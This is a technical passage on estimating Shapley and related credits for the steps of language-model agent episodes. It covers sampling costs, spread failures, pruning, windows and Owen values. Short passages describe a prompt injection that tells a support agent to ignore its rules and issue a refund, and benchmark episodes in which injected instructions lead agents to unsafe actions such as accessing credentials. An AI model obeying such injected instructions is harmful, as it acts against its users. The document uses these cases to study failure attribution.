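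In one test, Zhou and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict sepsis from hospital records with 25 measurements at each of 24 times, which LIME treats as 600 features. They explained the predictions for two patients, running each method 20 times and comparing the top one to five features across runs. With 1,000 samples, LIME's average Jaccard index was between 0.17 and 0.37. A linear model of 600 features has 601 unknowns, so 1,000 samples is not much more than the minimum needed to fit it. S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 samples, scored between 0.78 and 1.0.

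A small recurrent network can process 100,000 altered recordings with fairly little compute, but 100,000 rollouts of a 100-step language-model agent would cost about $550,000 at the earlier estimate of about $5.50 each. Two patients are also too few to establish how the required sample size grows with sequence length.

Visani and colleagues propose two indices for measuring stability over repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. The second index can detect instability that the first misses, such as when a step is always in the top five but its credit varies widely. Ten runs take ten times as many evaluations as one, which is manageable with a fast model but a serious burden when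 evaluations require rollouts.

### Errors that more samples cannot fix

LIME can give nearly the same explanation on every run and still describe the model poorly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network on eight tabular datasets. LIME's linear fits were almost identical from run to run, with average cosine similarities of 0.98 or higher. However, their average R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the fit reproduced, ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. On one housing dataset, the similarity was 0.999 but R² was only 0.30.

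A linear model fits poorly mainly because it cannot represent steps that matter only in combination. Suppose an episode fails only if p particular steps all keep their recorded actions. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed the equivalent case for images, a detector that responds only when all the parts of a shape are visible, and found that each part receives a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). Under a wide kernel, this is the difference between the average outcomes with one of the steps kept and with it removed. Failure is impossible when the step is removed and has probability 1/2^(p−1) when it is kept, because the other p − 1 steps must also be kept.

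A very narrow kernel gives a different answer because only masks that remove a single step count. Removing any one of the p steps prevents the failure, so each gets a coefficient of 1. A user can compute this limit from T + 1 evaluations, one with every step kept and one for each step removed on its own. The table compares both results with the Shapley value. Its last column gives the highest R² that any linear model can reach when all masks have equal weight.

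| Steps that must combine, p | LIME, wide kernel | LIME, narrow kernel | Shapley value | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With ten such steps, LIME's coefficients add up to 0.02 or 10, depending on the kernel, while the total effect is 1. A larger sample makes either estimate more precise but doesn't remove the difference between them. KernelSHAP doesn't show which steps work together either, but the credits it assigns to the steps add up to 1.

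Some kernel widths can make an important feature disappear from LIME's explanation, even if the model being explained is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this for the tabular version of LIME, which records only whether each feature falls in the same range of values as in the input being explained.

More flexible surrogates can fit better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear model with a *neural decision tree*, whose splits are gradual instead of abrupt. This raised R² from 0.30 to 0.96 on the housing data. On handwritten digits, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.58, but the similarity between runs fell from 0.98 to 0.82.

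R² is harder to interpret when each coalition value comes from one pass/fail rollout. In the earlier example of evenly spread failure probabilities, outcome noise would limit even a perfect model to an R² of about 0.2. Running some coalitions twice, as described earlier, shows how much of a low R² comes from noise and how much from the linear model's poor fit.

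## What happens when a failure is spread across many steps?

Researchers studying agent failures usually look for one bad decision. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, describes episodes of dozens or hundreds of steps in which a single early decision introduces the error. But an episode can also fail because many steps each made things slightly worse. Such a *spread failure* is much harder to explain with Shapley values, because the values have to add up to the total effect D, so if T steps share it equally, each gets only D/T.

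An error of 0.05 is tolerable for a credit of 0.8 but too large for a credit of 0.008, and the error has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. Random error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to grow with T².

### How many rollouts does an even spread need?

Suppose the user wants each credit to have a standard error of q times its own size, or qD/T. In permutation sampling with one rollout per coalition, a sampled contribution has variance V + 2s², as derived earlier. If each step adds D/T whatever other steps are present, V is zero, and the average over m walks has variance 2s²/m. Setting this equal to (qD/T)² gives

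$$m = \frac{2s^2T^2}{q^2D^2}$$

With s² = 0.1, D = 0.8 and q = 0.2, about 8 walks are enough if one step carries the whole effect, because that step's credit is D instead of D/T and the number of walks no longer grows with T². If the effect is spread evenly, 10 steps require about 780 walks and 100 steps require about 78,000.

Each walk has about T rollouts of T steps each, so the total number of agent steps is about 2s²T⁴/(q²D²). The 100-step episode would need about 7.8 million rollouts, or 780 million agent steps. At the earlier estimate of $5.50 per rollout, the explanation would cost about $43 million.

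The T⁴ growth applies to failures that spread across more steps as episodes get longer. If only 10 of the 100 steps share the effect, 780 walks are enough, each with 100 rollouts of 100 steps, for a total of 7.8 million agent steps. This total grows with T² as long as the number of contributing steps stays at 10.

These figures are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that the effects of the steps add up, that every coalition has the same outcome noise, and that all rollouts are independent and run to full length. The noise of 0.1 is low for a pass/fail outcome. If the failure probability rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 as steps join, the average variance of a single result is about 0.2, which doubles all the figures. But real shares are rarely equal, and a step with five times the average share needs only a twenty-fifth of the walks.

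### Can one rollout serve every step?

In permutation sampling, each rollout informs the estimates for only two steps. Suppose instead that each of M rollouts keeps a random half of the steps, and the user fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does with equal weights. When M is much larger than T, the variance of each coefficient is about 4s²/M, by the formula given earlier for LIME. The same target as before then requires

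$$M = \frac{4s^2T^2}{q^2D^2}$$

This is of order T² rollouts and T³ agent steps.

| Steps sharing the effect | Credit of each | Rollouts, permutation sampling | Rollouts, random halves | Agent steps, permutation sampling | Agent steps, random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 7,800 | 1,600 | 78,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 7.8 million | 160,000 | 780 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 7.8 billion | 16 million | 7.8 trillion | 16 billion |

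Estimating the credit of just one of the 100 steps would also take about 160,000 rollouts, half with the step kept and half with it removed. The linear model therefore needs no extra rollouts to estimate the other 99 credits, but it still needs as many as it takes to measure one small effect through noise.

Random halves estimate Shapley values here only because the effects add up. KernelSHAP's mixture of coalition sizes doesn't require additive effects. On the same additive failure, it takes about 2.6 times as many rollouts as random halves at T = 100, and this factor grows with the logarithm of T.

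*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* gives a guarantee that also holds when steps interact. A step's Shapley value is the weighted average outcome of the coalitions that contain it, minus the weighted average outcome of those that don't. The paper's SVARM algorithm keeps running estimates of both averages for every step and updates many of them with each coalition. After M evaluations, the bound on the variance of one credit is of order (log T)/M, compared with T/M for permutation sampling. To keep the relative error fixed, the bounds therefore require of order T² log T evaluations for SVARM and T³ for permutation sampling. With pass/fail rollouts, SVARM's bound guarantees the standard error of 0.0016 in the 100-step example after about 2 million rollouts.

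### When failure takes a certain number of errors

Outcome noise is responsible for the T² in these formulas. An example without noise shows what remains when it is gone.

Suppose an agent can tolerate some errors, and an episode fails exactly when at least k of T equally harmful steps go wrong. In a walk that adds these steps one at a time, only the k-th step added turns success into failure. Voting bodies work the same way. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021) calls the voter who brings a coalition up to its quota the *pivot*. A voter's Shapley value is the share of orderings in which that voter is the pivot.

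With T equal steps, each contribution is 1 with probability 1/T and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (1/T)(1 − 1/T), and a standard error of q/T requires

$$m = \frac{T-1}{q^2}$$

For q = 0.2, that is 225 walks at T = 10, 2,475 at T = 100 and about 25,000 at T = 1,000. One of Ushioda and colleagues' bounds gives a similar figure. It guarantees that, at T = 100, about 3,600 orders keep the average relative error below 20% with 95% probability. This number also grows roughly in proportion to T.

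If the game is *monotone*, meaning that keeping one more recorded step never turns a failure into a success, the user can find the pivot in a walk by binary search instead of evaluating every coalition. At T = 100, the user first evaluates the coalition of the first 50 steps in the order. If it fails, the pivot is among those 50, and otherwise it is among the rest. Repeating this takes 7 evaluations at T = 100 and 10 at T = 1,000. At T = 100, the 2,475 walks then need about 17,000 evaluations instead of 250,000.

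Noise undermines both savings. One misleading rollout can send the search into the wrong half, so each comparison needs repeated rollouts, especially near the pivot. Noise also raises the variance of a contribution, from about 0.01 to 0.21 when s² = 0.1, which brings the required number of walks back to about 80,000.

Ushioda and colleagues have a faster algorithm for voting bodies, which relies on a voter with more votes being at least as powerful as one with fewer. If all voters have the same number of votes, it finds every Shapley value exactly from a single ordering of the voters. The number of votes each voter has is public, but the relative importance of an agent's steps is what the user is trying to find out.

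### Causal Agent Replay

Published tests that use Shapley values to find joint causes of agent failures involve far fewer steps. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* is the most direct attempt to split credit for a language-model agent's failure by re-running the agent. It treats an episode as a *structural causal model*, in which a fixed mechanism determines each variable from earlier variables and chance. The variables are the state the agent sees, the action its model samples, the result the tool returns, and a final score between 0 and 1.

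The user can intervene on a step in five ways: redraw the action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that step on. Attribution uses the redraw because it leaves the policy and the state unchanged and shows how much the outcome depended on that draw.

The single-step estimator keeps the actions before step k, redraws step k, and runs the agent forward K times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run and gives a confidence interval for the difference. But running forward also redraws every later step. If step 2 of 3 decides the outcome, redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so step 1 appears to matter even if it had no effect.

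Shah handles a failure spread across many steps with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. This is the last step at which deciding again would prevent the failure. In Shah's main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the refund tool. The rule picks the decision rather than the tool call that carried it out.

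A spread failure has no such point. In the even 100-step example, redrawing from step 90 onwards covers 11 steps and lowers the failure probability by 0.088. With 100 rollouts for each step and another 100 of the full record, that is about the smallest statistically significant drop, so the rule would typically pick a step near 90. With 10,000 rollouts, it would pick one near 99. The chosen step depends on the number of rollouts, even though steps 90 and 99 are no different from the others.

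When several steps jointly cause a failure, Shah provides the Shapley estimator described earlier. It samples permutations, pairs each with its reverse, never caches coalition values, and stops at a fixed budget. It also doesn't use the common shortcut of ending a walk once the coalition value is close to the total, because a decisive late step might then get no credit.

Shah checked both estimators on simulated processes with known answers. When the middle step of three decided the outcome, the single-step estimator identified it, and redrawing the next step had no significant effect. The other process, described at the start, had two joint causes, and the Shapley estimator gave them 0.44 and 0.45.

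The true total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the exact Shapley value of each is 0.455. The estimates are close to this value. Their sum also matches the total, but this is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because individual credits can be wrong and still add up to the right total. On the same process, the single-step effects would be 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to far more than the total. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the later step, although both are equally responsible.

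The test has only three steps and therefore eight coalitions, so the user could evaluate all of them. With two equal causes, about 40 walks are enough for a relative error of 20%, compared with 78,000 when the failure is spread evenly over 100 steps. The result supports the design and the code, but it is no evidence that the estimator would be practical to run on a long episode.

### Equal credits, different repairs

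Even with exact credits, a user may not know what to fix. In the threshold example, every step has a Shapley value of 1/T whatever k is. But correcting any one step prevents the failure if k = T, while the user has to correct all of them if k = 1.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems in which several agents exchange messages. Its method replaces selected messages with correct versions, replays the rest of the workflow, and looks for *minimal repairs*, which are sets of changes that fix the failure only if every change is included. For two messages, it finds one repair containing both if both must change, or two single-message repairs if either change is enough. Shapley values would not distinguish these cases, since each message would get ½ in both.

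In 90 simulated workflows with 6 to 14 candidate messages, testing one message at a time missed every repair that required two changes. Computing exact Shapley values took an average of about 3,285 replays per workflow. The two messages with the highest Shapley values formed the right repair whenever both had to change, but always choosing two messages is wrong when changing one is enough. Searching directly for minimal repairs found every one with about 25 replays.

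The method tests only pairs of messages from different agents, where neither message leads to the other. In a single agent's episode, each step depends on the steps before it, so no pair qualifies. Li, Song and colleagues included 30 workflows with sequential pairs of errors as a control, and the method produced no answer for any of them.

Listing minimal repairs also becomes impractical when a failure has many causes. Suppose an episode fails once 60 of its 100 equal steps go wrong, and all 100 did. Any 41 corrections repair it, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose them. Without noise, a binary search over how many steps to correct would find the number 41 in only seven runs, and that number would be more informative to the user than a list of 100 credits of 0.01.

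Other diagnostic methods run into the same difficulty. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) draws a graph of an agent's errors and measures how many of the contributing errors would no longer lead to the failure if the user fixed a given one. With ten parallel errors, each fix would stop only about a tenth of them. The paper's automated version simplifies this measure by having a language model judge whether each error is a bottleneck, yes or no. When a failure is spread across many steps, the correct answer would be "no" for every error.

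When changing one step is enough to fix a run, that step may not be where the failure began. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that skips reading a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund amount would fix the run. Both changes count under the paper's score, and the paper cautions that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause.

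### A benchmark with distant and joint causes

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built from 1,351 recorded episodes. The recordings come from AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, and from Stage and Canary, two parts of the security benchmark Agent3Sigma. The behaviour to explain is an unsafe action in 532 episodes, a refusal in 410, and an action that served the user's task in the other 409.

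The researchers divided each recording into components, such as a message or a tool call together with its result. A language model labelled exactly one component as the primary cause, and human reviewers checked the labels. For unsafe actions, the labels can also include an *attack chain*, the components through which the attacker's influence spread, and an *execution chain*, the components that carried out the action. In one example, a series of messages builds a pretext, a later instruction is the primary cause, and the agent then makes several tool calls that lead to it accessing credentials.

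Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods that don't rerun the agent. Both use the probability that a language model assigns to the recorded behaviour. *Incremental attribution* reveals the components in order and scores each by how much it raises the log-probability. *Leave-one-out attribution* removes one component from the full record and scores it by how much the log-probability falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the primary cause first when that cause came immediately before the behaviour and when it came earlier.

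| Behaviour | Incremental, immediately before | Incremental, earlier | Leave-one-out, immediately before | Leave-one-out, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action serving the task | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |

Distant causes were harder to find in every comparison. The perfect scores are uninformative because those cases had only two candidates. Cases with more distant causes also had more candidates on average, so part of the decline would occur even if distance itself made no difference. Another explanation for the leave-one-out results is that later components often repeat or act on what an earlier one contained, so removing the original changes the probability very little. All masked replay methods share this weakness.

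Joint causes gave mixed results. Among its three highest-ranked components, leave-one-out attribution found 64% to 90% of the execution chains' components but only 21% to 29% of the attack chains'. Chen and colleagues conclude that chains are consistently harder to recover than primary causes, but their own numbers don't fully support this. On Canary's unsafe actions, leave-one-out had an average precision of 0.78 for execution chains and a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.53 for primary causes. (The two measures are the same when there is one component to find.)

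The benchmark also provides little evidence about failures with many small causes. About 24% of the unsafe actions have an attack chain and 40% have an execution chain, but the average chain contains only about one and a half components. The longest recording has 97 components, while group averages range from 7 to 22. The labels can't represent equal causes because Chen and colleagues require one primary cause. They expect that annotators would be less consistent if they listed several equivalent causes. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a failure spread evenly across steps would receive an arbitrary label.

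It is unclear how common such failures are. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) blacked out the screen at 10 or 20 moments while a trained agent played the video game Pong. Undoing one or two of the blackouts restored the original score, because the agent recovered from the others within a few moves. So a run can contain many errors even when only one or two of them cause the failure. But Pong allows quick recovery, so it may be a poor guide to long software tasks, where small mistakes can remain in the code. The researchers acknowledge that their own method needs more computation as the number of causes grows, and could be impractical when there are many.

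### Are the top-ranked steps really the worst?

A program that explains a spread failure will still rank the steps, even if they all contributed equally. Suppose a user runs 1,000 walks on the even 100-step example, which takes 100,000 rollouts and costs about $550,000. Every step has a true credit of 0.008, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.014. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.043 and the lowest about −0.027, and around 29 steps will wrongly appear to have made failure less likely.

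The top step would seem responsible for 5% of the failure instead of 1%. If the user repeated the procedure with new rollouts, the two lists of the top ten steps would share one step on average, the same as two lists drawn at random.

Small real differences are almost as hard to detect. Suppose one step has a credit of 0.0088 and another 0.0072. For the gap to be twice its standard error, permutation sampling needs about 625,000 walks, or 62 million rollouts. Random halves reduce this to about 1.25 million rollouts, which is still far too many for one comparison.

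Looking only for the few steps that contributed most to the failure doesn't avoid the problem. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) treats finding the players (here, steps) with the highest Shapley values as a separate task from estimating every value, and notes that the set of top players may not be unique. A search for the top ten steps can save work when there is a clear gap between the tenth and eleventh values, but there is no such gap when the failure is spread evenly.

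Rankings can be unreliable even without rollouts. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) applied significance tests to SHAP and LIME explanations of neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including census and credit records. For more than a quarter of inputs, the tests could not verify the top-ranked feature at the 5% level. Rankings of an agent's steps are likely to be less reliable, because noise in the outcomes adds to the error from sampling coalitions. A list of steps should at least show confidence intervals, and steps whose intervals overlap heavily should share a rank.

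### Measuring the total for a group of steps

The combined effect of many steps can be easy to measure even when no single step's effect is measurable. In the same example, the last 50 steps have a combined effect of 0.4. Estimating it with a relative error of 20% takes about 31 pairs of rollouts, where one rollout in each pair keeps those steps and the other redraws them.

If the user divides the episode into ten blocks of ten steps and treats each block as one player, each block has a credit of 0.08. Estimating these credits takes about 780 walks of 10 rollouts each, or 780,000 agent steps, which is a thousandth of the number needed to credit every step separately. Each credit is ten times as large, so the user needs a hundredth as many walks, and each walk has a tenth as many rollouts.

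To get the full reduction in rollouts, you have to keep or remove all the steps in a block together. Estimating them separately and adding up their credits would take about 7,100 walks of 100 rollouts each to reach the same accuracy, because the sum includes the noise from every estimate.

A block total can hide steps whose effects cancel out. If five steps each raise the failure probability by 0.02 and five others each lower it by 0.02, the block gets a credit of zero. The choice of blocks therefore matters, and the next section describes methods for choosing them.

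### Pooling many episodes

A user can also combine similar decisions from different episodes. Suppose a coding agent often edits a file without reading it first, and each such edit raises the probability of failure by 0.008. No single edit stands out in one episode, but an episode with 30 of them has a failure probability 0.24 higher than a similar episode with none. About 220 episodes of each kind are enough to estimate that difference with a relative error of 20%. These can be ordinary runs, perhaps already recorded, and they require no coalitions.

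The comparison may be misleading with recorded runs, because the agent may skip reading mainly when a task is large, and large tasks may fail more often for other reasons. A safer test randomly assigns each task either to an agent that must read first or to one that behaves as usual. This measures the effect of requiring the agent to read first, including side effects such as a longer context.

Pooling changes the question from why this run failed to what kind of decision raises the failure rate. Li, Lee and colleagues similarly argue that their versions of SHAP and LIME cannot explain a specific trajectory, because these versions drew new random events for every rerun instead of keeping those of the recorded episode. If a tool was offline during the recorded run, for example, most new runs will not include the outage, so averaging them reveals little about its role. Their own method reuses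 recorded transitions while a run stays on the recorded path, but this rarely helps with a language-model agent.

Running more episodes gives a better estimate of a step's average effect, but it doesn't show whether that step caused a particular failure. Suppose a randomised test shows that 30% of runs fail when the agent skips reading and 20% fail when it reads first. Then reading first would have prevented at least a third of the failures that followed skipped reading. It could have prevented all of them, because reading first might also cause some failures that skipping avoids. A larger test would make the two failure rates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow that range much.

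## How much does grouping steps save?

Longer episodes need more coalitions because they have more players. Merging steps into groups can limit this growth, and how much compute it saves depends on whether the groups grow with the episode. If the user always divides the episode into ten blocks, 1,000 steps need no more coalitions than 100 steps for the same absolute error, and total compute grows with T instead of T². If every block has ten steps, there are T/10 players, so compute still grows with T² but is about ten times smaller.

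### How TimeSHAP prunes the past

TimeSHAP, which explains recurrent networks, merges the oldest events of a sequence into one player and leaves the recent ones separate. Bento and colleagues decide how many to merge with a scan that starts from the end of the sequence:

1. Set i = T − 1, so that the older part contains every event except the latest.
2. Treat events 1 to i as one player and the remaining events as the other.
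3. Evaluate the four coalitions of these two players.
4. Compute the exact Shapley value of the older part.
5. If its absolute value is below a tolerance η, merge events 1 to i and stop. Otherwise, lower i by 1 and return to step 2.

With only two players, the Shapley value in step 4 is

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing) + v(N) - v(\text{recent})\bigr]$$

The values of v(∅) and v(N) are the same for every split, so each further split takes only two new evaluations. A scan that leaves g players takes 2g evaluations, and one that reaches the start of the sequence takes 2T. TimeSHAP then runs KernelSHAP on the remaining players. In one of the paper's examples, the scan merged 277 of the 286 events in an account history.

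Bento and colleagues' 2021 tests used 1,000 sequences that their fraud model had flagged, with up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation. That is enough to compute exact Shapley values for about 15 players.

| Tolerance | Median length | Longest sequence | Exact values possible | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27% | 1.19 |
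| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 37% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 79% | 0.68 |

The last column shows the standard deviation of the Shapley values over ten runs, divided by their mean. At the tolerance the researchers chose, 0.025, the standard deviation was therefore still typically about as large as the mean.

The column also averages over different events before and after pruning. Pruning reduces the number of players, which makes each estimate more accurate, but it also removes many old events with credits near zero. Those events can have very large ratios because their means are near zero, so removing them would lower the average even if the estimates for recent events were no better. Sequences with exact values may explain more of the fall. If those sequences had no variation between runs and every sequence counted equally, the others would have averaged about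 1.9 without pruning and 3.2 at a tolerance of 0.05. The others are the longest sequences, so this doesn't show that pruning made any of them less stable. A clearer test would compare the same recent events before and after pruning.

### Do old steps matter little?

Pruning saves the most when old events have little influence. In the fraud data, events more than five places before the latest one contributed around zero on average. But in many sequences, an event between 5 and 20 places back had a high contribution. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object that the important part of a time series can be anywhere, for instance when a model looks for an anomaly.

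The scan offers some protection against hiding an important step, because it measures the credit of the older part before merging it. Suppose a mistake at step 3 decides a 100-step agent run. The older part's credit stays above the tolerance until that part contains only steps 1 and 2, so the scan merges those two and leaves 99 players. The mistake remains visible, but pruning saves almost no computation.

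The result is similar when the failure is spread over many steps. If 100 steps each add 0.008 to the probability of failure, the scan can merge only three of them at a tolerance of 0.025. In general, it merges about η/D of the steps, however long the episode is.

The scan merges important early steps when their effects cancel out. Suppose step 5 raises the probability of failure by 0.3, step 12 lowers it by 0.3, and nothing else matters before step 90. The scan merges steps 1 to 89 because their total effect is zero, so the explanation shows neither step's effect.

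Old steps can also seem unimportant because the recent ones are enough to cause the failure. In the earlier example, an episode fails if at least 60 of its 100 equal steps go wrong, and all 100 did. If redrawn steps always go right, then when the scan reaches i = 40, the recent 60 steps cause the failure by themselves and the older 40 do not. The older steps therefore get a credit of 0, and the scan merges them.

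TimeSHAP then recalculates the credits with the 60 recent steps as separate players. The merged block now receives 0.66 and each recent step about 0.006. Without merging, every step would receive 0.01, so the first 40 would receive 0.4 together. The credit for these 40 steps is therefore 0, 0.4 or 0.66, depending only on the grouping.

Outcome noise also increases the number of rollouts the scan needs. With K rollouts per coalition, the older part's credit has a variance of s²/K. If s² = 0.1, reducing the standard error to half the 0.025 tolerance takes 640 rollouts per coalition. A full scan of 100 steps then takes 128,000 rollouts, nearly as many as the 160,000 needed to estimate all 100 credits in the evenly spread failure. With fewer rollouts, the scan will tend to stop too early, because it ends as soon as one estimate falls below the tolerance, even if by chance.

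### Fixed and sliding windows

WindowSHAP can be applied without assuming which part of the sequence matters. Its simplest version cuts the sequence into windows of equal length and treats each window as a player. *Why Groups Matter (2024)* describes the general form, the *group Shapley value*, which applies the usual formula to whole groups instead of individual players.

Nayebi and colleagues measured the reduction in computing time on a recurrent network that predicted the recovery of brain-injury patients from 62 variables over 120 hours. Treating each variable in each hour as a player gives 7,440 players, and KernelSHAP took 104 seconds per explanation. Merging ten hours at a time cut the number of players tenfold and the computing time by 80%. The reduction would be far larger with the exact formula, whose computing time grows exponentially with the number of players, because KernelSHAP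 only samples coalitions.

*ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining alarms from industrial sensors, compares computing SHAP values for groups with computing individual values and then adding them up. As the time window grew, the second approach soon took longer than the paper's limit for real-time use, because it had to calculate more and more values.

Nayebi and colleagues tested the quality of the explanations by altering the time points with the highest credits and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. They used 50 cases from each of three medical datasets. WindowSHAP matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on nearly every measure. It may have had an advantage over KernelSHAP because the researchers tuned its settings for each dataset, while KernelSHAP had none to tune.

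They also suggest that windows work well because opposite credits at neighbouring time points cancel, which shows that the window is unimportant. This cancellation helps if the opposite credits are sampling errors, but it hides real ones, such as those for the agent's steps 5 and 12.

A sliding window needs even fewer evaluations. At each position, the steps inside the window form one player and all the other steps form a second, so computing the window's exact credit takes four coalitions. Two of these, the empty one and the full one, are the same at every position and need evaluating only once. *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) averages the credits of all the windows that contain a given step. With 100 steps, a window of 10 and a shift of 5, there are 19 positions and 40 evaluations.

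Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested several methods on 30 artificial series of 200 time points, using a hand-written classifier whose relevant segments they knew. Cosine similarity measures how closely the credits matched the intended ones, and precision is the share of time points marked relevant that were actually relevant.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Seconds for 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|
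| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.91 | 0.49 | 6 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding window | 0.91 | 0.54 | 9 |
| WindowSHAP, fixed windows | 0.80 | 0.61 | 534 |
| WindowSHAP, repeated splitting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 56 |

The sliding windows have low precision because credit spreads to neighbouring time points. A second version of TSHAP joins adjacent windows with substantial credit into one region and computes the credit of the whole region. This raised precision to 0.95 but lowered the share of relevant points found from 98% to 78%.

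For agents, a more serious weakness of the two-player calculation is that it measures a window's effect only when the window is removed from the full record or added to an empty one. In the example where it takes 60 of the 100 errors to cause a failure, removing any ten steps leaves 90 errors, and the run still fails. Keeping only ten steps leaves 10 errors, and the run succeeds. Every ten-step window therefore gets zero credit, although the total effect is 1.

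### Owen values for nested groups

Fixed windows give one credit per group. Time-series methods often divide that credit equally among the steps in the window, which doesn't distinguish one step from another. The *Owen value* keeps the groups but gives each step its own credit. Like the Shapley value, it averages a step's marginal contributions over the orders in which steps can join, but it uses only the orders in which a group's members join one after another. The credits within a group sum to the group's own Shapley value.

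Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, use Owen values to explain why a bank's loss forecast changed. Every coalition that the calculation needs consists of some complete groups and at most one incomplete group. For T steps in g equal groups, Mei and Lin's formula gives at most

$$2^g + g\,2^{g-1}\bigl(2^{T/g} - 2\bigr)$$

evaluations. Twenty steps in four groups take 976 evaluations instead of 1,048,576.

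Mei and Lin stress that this saving comes from dividing the credit differently, not from calculating the Shapley values faster. Suppose an agent copies a wrong account number at step 1, and the run fails if it uses the number at step 2 or step 3. The Shapley values are 2/3 for step 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. If steps 1 and 2 form a group, the Owen values are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If steps 1 and 3 form the group instead, the values for steps 2 and 3 swap. Mei and Lin therefore recommend defining groups before looking at any results.

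Groups can themselves contain groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that game theorists call the resulting credits Winter values, though papers on explanation often use the name Owen value for these as well. (*Owen sampling* is something else. As Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out, it estimates ordinary Shapley values and uses no groups.)

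Exact calculation takes far fewer evaluations when the groups are nested. The usual structure, a binary tree, divides the episode in half, then each half in half again, down to single steps. While working within one half, the calculation keeps or removes the other half as a whole. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows that a balanced tree with d levels takes on the order of 4ᵈ evaluations. Such a tree has T = 2ᵈ steps at the bottom, so the count is of order T², as the documentation for SHAP's *Exact explainer* also states. Reusing the results for repeated coalitions reduces it to about two-thirds of T².

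The table assumes exact coalition values and ten groups.

| Method | Evaluations | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of all steps | 2ᵀ | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Shapley values of g groups | 2ᵍ | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Each group against all other steps | 2g + 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Owen values, one level of groups | formula above | 5.2 million | about 10³⁴ |
| Owen values, balanced binary tree | about 2T²/3 | 7,300 | 670,000 |

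The second row also applies to TimeSHAP when pruning leaves g players, because the scan uses only coalitions of those same players.

A tree helps much less when the coalition values come from noisy rollouts. When a failure is spread evenly across the steps, each step's estimated credit is an average of about T noisy differences, but its true credit is only D/T. To reach the same relative error in every step's credit, the tree needs about two-thirds as many rollouts as permutation sampling, or roughly 11 million instead of 16 million for 128 steps with the earlier settings.

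### Splitting from coarse to fine

The Partition explainer in the SHAP software and the *ShapBPT* method can stop before expanding the whole tree. Both start with the whole input and repeatedly split the block with the largest credit, using two evaluations per split, until they reach the evaluation limit. Following one branch down to a single step, with every combination of the other blocks along the way, takes about 2T evaluations for T steps. For 1,024 steps, that is about 2,048 evaluations, compared with about 700,000 for the full tree.

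WindowSHAP has a similar version that splits every window whose credit exceeds a threshold. This works best when a few steps carry most of the effect. If 100 steps share an effect of 0.8 equally, a threshold of 0.06 stops the splitting at 16 windows, each with a credit of about 0.05. The same effect spread evenly over 1,000 steps would also give 16 windows. The result correctly shows that no region stands out, but finding individual credits would mean splitting every window down to single steps. Nayebi and colleagues caution that one threshold won't suit every case, because the credits have to sum to an output that varies from case to case.

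Like pruning, splitting by credit can miss effects that cancel, because the method never splits a window with a total credit of zero. The rule in the WindowSHAP paper also compares the signed credit with the threshold, so it would not split a window with a large negative credit either.

Where the splits fall also matters. Rashid and colleagues build the tree for an image by merging neighbouring regions of similar colour, because pixels in these regions are likely to have similar credits. They report that this finds the relevant object with fewer evaluations than cutting the image into rectangles.

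### Assuming that few interactions matter

Another approach keeps every step as a separate player but assumes that the outcome depends on only a few combinations of them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, apply this to language models that read long texts. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of inputs:

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

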